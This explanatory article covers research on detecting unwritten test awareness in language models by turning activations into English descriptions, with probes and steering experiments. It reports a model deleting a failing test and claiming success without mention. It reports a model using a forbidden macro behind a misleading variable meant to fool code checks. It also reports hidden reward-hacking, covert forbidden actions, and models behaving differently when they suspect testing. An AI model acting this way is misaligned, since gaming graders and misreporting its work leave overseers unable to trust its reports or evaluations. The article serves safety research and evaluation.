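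A model may also not work out that it was being tested until somebody asks. To find out what it had registered earlier, researchers examine the activations it computed while writing.

### What activations add to a transcript

A model computes its activations, A, from its weights and the text, T, so a grader who has only the transcript can't compute them. Let D be whether the model registered that it was in a test. A grader can learn at most I(D;T) bits about D from the text, and access to the activations can raise that limit to I(D;T,A). For example, suppose two equally likely models write exactly the same text, but only one registers the test. The text then provides zero bits about D, while an activation that is high in one model and low in the other provides one bit.

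An ideal reader with the model's weights and the text could compute the activations, so seeing them would add no Shannon information. If "registering the test" means that the activations are in a certain state, the weights and the text determine whether it happened. But it is hard to know which state to look for among billions of numbers.

### Turning an activation into a description

Researchers at Anthropic have built a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study and train them as follows:

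1. The original model processes a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token (a word or part of a word). This is a long list of numbers from a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt with h inserted in place of one token. It writes a description of under 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
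4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the average of |h − ĥ|².

The reconstructor learns by comparing its output with the true activation. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the reconstructor can rebuild h more accurately from its description. This favours informative descriptions, because h is harder to rebuild when a description omits something important about it.

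Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Their finished natural language autoencoders (NLAs) reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions miss much of what is in the activations.

The two copies could in principle reduce the reconstruction error by developing a private code that makes no sense to people. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Some early runs that skipped this step produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. When the step was included, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning. But the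 summaries may also have taught the verbaliser to describe activations as thoughts, whether or not that is accurate.

### What the models did not write

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after it learns that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

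Another example comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model. The instructions for one task ruled out scripts, Python and macros. The model relied on a macro regardless, and its script began by setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to True, although nothing later in the script needed that variable. The model wrote nothing about a grader, but one description of its activations called the variable a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

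Anthropic reports this in the model's system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks. A grader could tell from the script alone that the variable was false. The activations add evidence about the variable's purpose, which helps distinguish an attempt to deceive from a careless label.

The same card describes a task in which Mythos Preview had to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of its activations at about 10% of tokens referred to a grader, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". The instructions had mentioned a reward, which makes these references less surprising. Anthropic did not test whether the unwritten thoughts about a grader affected what the model did in either case.

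### How often it happens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. For each transcript, they obtained descriptions of the model's activations at 50 random tokens from its responses, and counted the model as aware of being tested if at least one description referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, it never wrote that it suspected a test.

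For comparison, they examined 50 transcripts of ordinary work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Two counted as aware, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence of awareness. The counting rule also magnifies small errors. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, 4.9% of transcripts would count as aware.

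The rule can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test as a whole, the model's written text showed awareness more often than the descriptions did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so 50 random tokens could easily miss the passage where the model mentioned a test. Even the descriptions taken next to such a passage did not mention a test.

Anthropic removed simulated conversations that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, then examined one activation at the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns in the rest. The model showed evaluation awareness in some form in 7.6% of these turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that summarises the card, divides the 7.6% into 6.5% of turns where awareness appeared only in the activations, 0.8% where it appeared only in the text, and 0.3% where it appeared in both.

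The rate is much higher when the unit is a whole conversation, because a single turn is enough to count it:

| Unit | Simulated conversations | Ordinary use of Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with unwritten awareness | 6.5% | About 0.3% (7 of roughly 2,700) |
| Conversations with unwritten awareness | 28.7% | At most 1.5% (7 of 465) |

If each turn had an independent 6.5% chance of showing unwritten awareness of being tested, 28.5% of five-turn conversations would show it at least once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives about 29% of transcripts, which matches the rate per conversation. Most full investigations, which each contain several conversations, showed some awareness, partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test.

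The difference from Claude Code is large in either unit, but ordinary coding is also less dramatic than the simulated scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of awareness might be more common in real high-stakes situations.

Later system cards use different measures, so their figures don't form a single trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote significantly more often than earlier models about being tested. The card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, describes high levels of awareness of being tested that the model didn't put in writing, but no sudden increase over earlier models.

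*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 found evaluation awareness in the activations in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A transcript counts only if a judge model finds that the awareness is connected to a concrete choice by the model. The 28.7% for Mythos Preview was counted under a looser rule, so it isn't directly comparable with the 43%.

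### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Nobody has an independent record of what a model believes, so researchers can't check the descriptions directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made three changes that should affect how strongly Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

They first compared evaluations with ordinary use, as described above. They then had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, an exam question about a compound became a message from a chemist who had just made it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences could be due to chance. Finally, they applied a steering vector for being tested to the model's activations. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they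 subtracted it.

These results show that the descriptions respond to something related to testing, but each result has another possible explanation. A verbaliser that responded only to an exam-like format would also mention tests less often after the prompts became more realistic. The steering vector changed the activations that the verbaliser reads, so it could have changed the descriptions directly. The steering result therefore shows that the verbaliser can detect the idea of a test when researchers add it to the activations, but not that the idea was there before.

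Checks against outside evidence are more convincing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model used it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found training examples where somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

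Researchers can also check a description by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering vector, and added it to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

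The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and these patterns may not hold for claims about what the model was thinking.

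Different methods also disagree about which transcripts show awareness. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared NLA descriptions, probes and the model's own answers to a follow-up question. All three found more awareness in more suspicious scenarios, but their results correlated only weakly with one another. The methods may measure different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy. Probe readings on simulated conversations based on real Claude Code sessions resembled those on ordinary use, but the other two methods found markedly more awareness in the simulations.

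### Models trained to reveal or hide their suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues tried to make a model record in its text when it suspects a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then taught the model to keep using the symbol but stop writing about tests in its reasoning. An evaluator who knows what the symbol means can then see when the model recognises a test.

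How often the symbol appeared did depend on what the prompt said about testing. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and 94.3% when the prompt said this was a test. When the prompt said it wasn't a test, the rate was below 1% on every set of questions.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten probes and two other kinds of tool, all built from the original model and so without information about the code. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a tool scores a random answer with the symbol higher than a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The best tool of each kind had a median AUC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and on one set none did clearly better than chance. The researchers did not test NLAs.

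The symbol is an imperfect record of suspicion. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had recognised as test questions, but slightly less often on those where the model had written that the request was meant to test it. A tool that detected only suspicion about the purpose of the request would score poorly even if it worked perfectly.

A model can behave differently in tests even when its written reasoning doesn't mention being tested. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a paper by Montoya, Haskins and Adams for a workshop at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, studied models trained to write Python code differently in tests. The models added type hints (optional notes about what kind of data a piece of code expects) more often in test-like contexts. The researchers resampled parts of the models' reasoning until they detected no mention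 of a test. One model, based on Nemotron, still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts than in matched ordinary ones. For a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the difference was 65.3 points.

The text therefore still contained evidence, but only a reader who knew about the habit could interpret it. If each response either has type hints or doesn't, such a reader could tell the two kinds of context apart from one piece of Qwen's code with (1 + 0.653)/2, or about 83%, accuracy. For Nemotron, the accuracy would be 53.5%.

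Probes trained on contexts unrelated to programming also distinguished the two kinds of context, with an AUC of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen. If the probes' scores followed two bell curves of equal width, these figures would correspond to accuracies of about 73% and 65%. Montoya and colleagues' probes had an easier task than Donnelly and colleagues' tools, because they could use any difference between test-like and ordinary prompts. Donnelly and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had recognised a particular prompt as a test.

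### Whether the suspicion changes behaviour

A model that recognises tests may not be a concern if it behaves the same way in ordinary use. To check this, Anthropic has suppressed activations associated with evaluation awareness and repeated its tests. In an early version of Mythos Preview, this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. The model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

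The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. The most effective vector came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed. Suppressing it made the model write about tests less often and misbehave more. But control vectors, such as one contrasting a train arriving with a train leaving, sometimes changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount. Some of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model's activations, regardless of which vector is used.

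Anthropic also studied unwritten thoughts about graders in a slightly different version of Mythos 5, and this time tested their effect. These thoughts became more common during training on programming tasks where the model could exploit its grader. When the researchers suppressed the related activations, the model spent less effort advertising its good conduct and declaring that it had followed instructions. Its reward fell, but the substance of its solutions mostly stayed the same.

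In a post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The 43% figure is a judge model's opinion that awareness shaped a choice, which is weaker evidence than comparing Mythos 5.2's behaviour with and without that awareness.

### Using descriptions in an investigation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an investigator find a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the documents, reward models gave such recipes higher scores.

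The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just find the odd behaviours. Agents with an NLA could do this without searching the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. A tool that breaks activations into recognisable features did not reliably help.

NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. But agents that could search only the earliest training data, which included the invented documents, often found those documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and an NLA did not help these agents further. NLAs also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases.

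Some descriptions named the invented study even though it was not in the NLA's training text. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. A description can therefore combine information from the activation and the verbaliser's weights. Both are evidence about what the model knows, but only the activation is evidence that the model was using that knowledge when it wrote a particular recipe.

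The result also depended on technical choices. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Before grading the agents' reports, the researchers changed an earlier rubric to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The change was reasonable because the old rubric had undervalued such evidence, but it also made it easier for agents with tools like NLAs to succeed.

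### Access for outside evaluators

Developers decide how much access outside evaluators get, and many evaluators can see only a model's outputs. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues that outputs are no longer enough. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants evaluators to have a model's full written reasoning, its activations, permission to train it further, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer suppresses a model's awareness that it is being tested in the developer's own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

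Apollo supports its case with an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the parts of o3's reasoning that mentioned a test, its rate of covert, forbidden actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read answers could not have run this experiment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, which is a good reason to let others check.

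Apollo goes further and says that when tests are run without deeper access, evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects the results. The evidence doesn't support this as a general rule. Knecht and colleagues, whom Donnelly and colleagues cite, found that adding or removing written evaluation awareness had at most small effects on the answers of several open models.

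Apollo also argues that signs in activations are harder to hide through training than signs in text. This may be true, but training a model to satisfy a grader that reads its activations might make them less revealing. Similarly, rewarding a grader's approval made written reasoning less useful in Anwar and colleagues' experiments. An NLA may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that can't describe the trigger for its own hidden behaviour, even though other tools can detect it.

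An evaluator with access to activations may still reach the wrong verdict. White-box tools had mixed results in AuditBench, and in the sandbagging game the probes gave useful evidence, but the blue team did not trust it enough to use it. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for the open model Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 high-end processors, and reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

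An outside evaluator can't build an NLA from activations alone, because both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model. The developer would have to share the weights, let the evaluator train the NLA on the developer's computers, or provide a finished one. An evaluator who received only the NLA's descriptions would have to trust the developer's tool. To tell a real suspicion from a false detail, the evaluator would need to be able to change the prompts, suppress activations and see what the model did.
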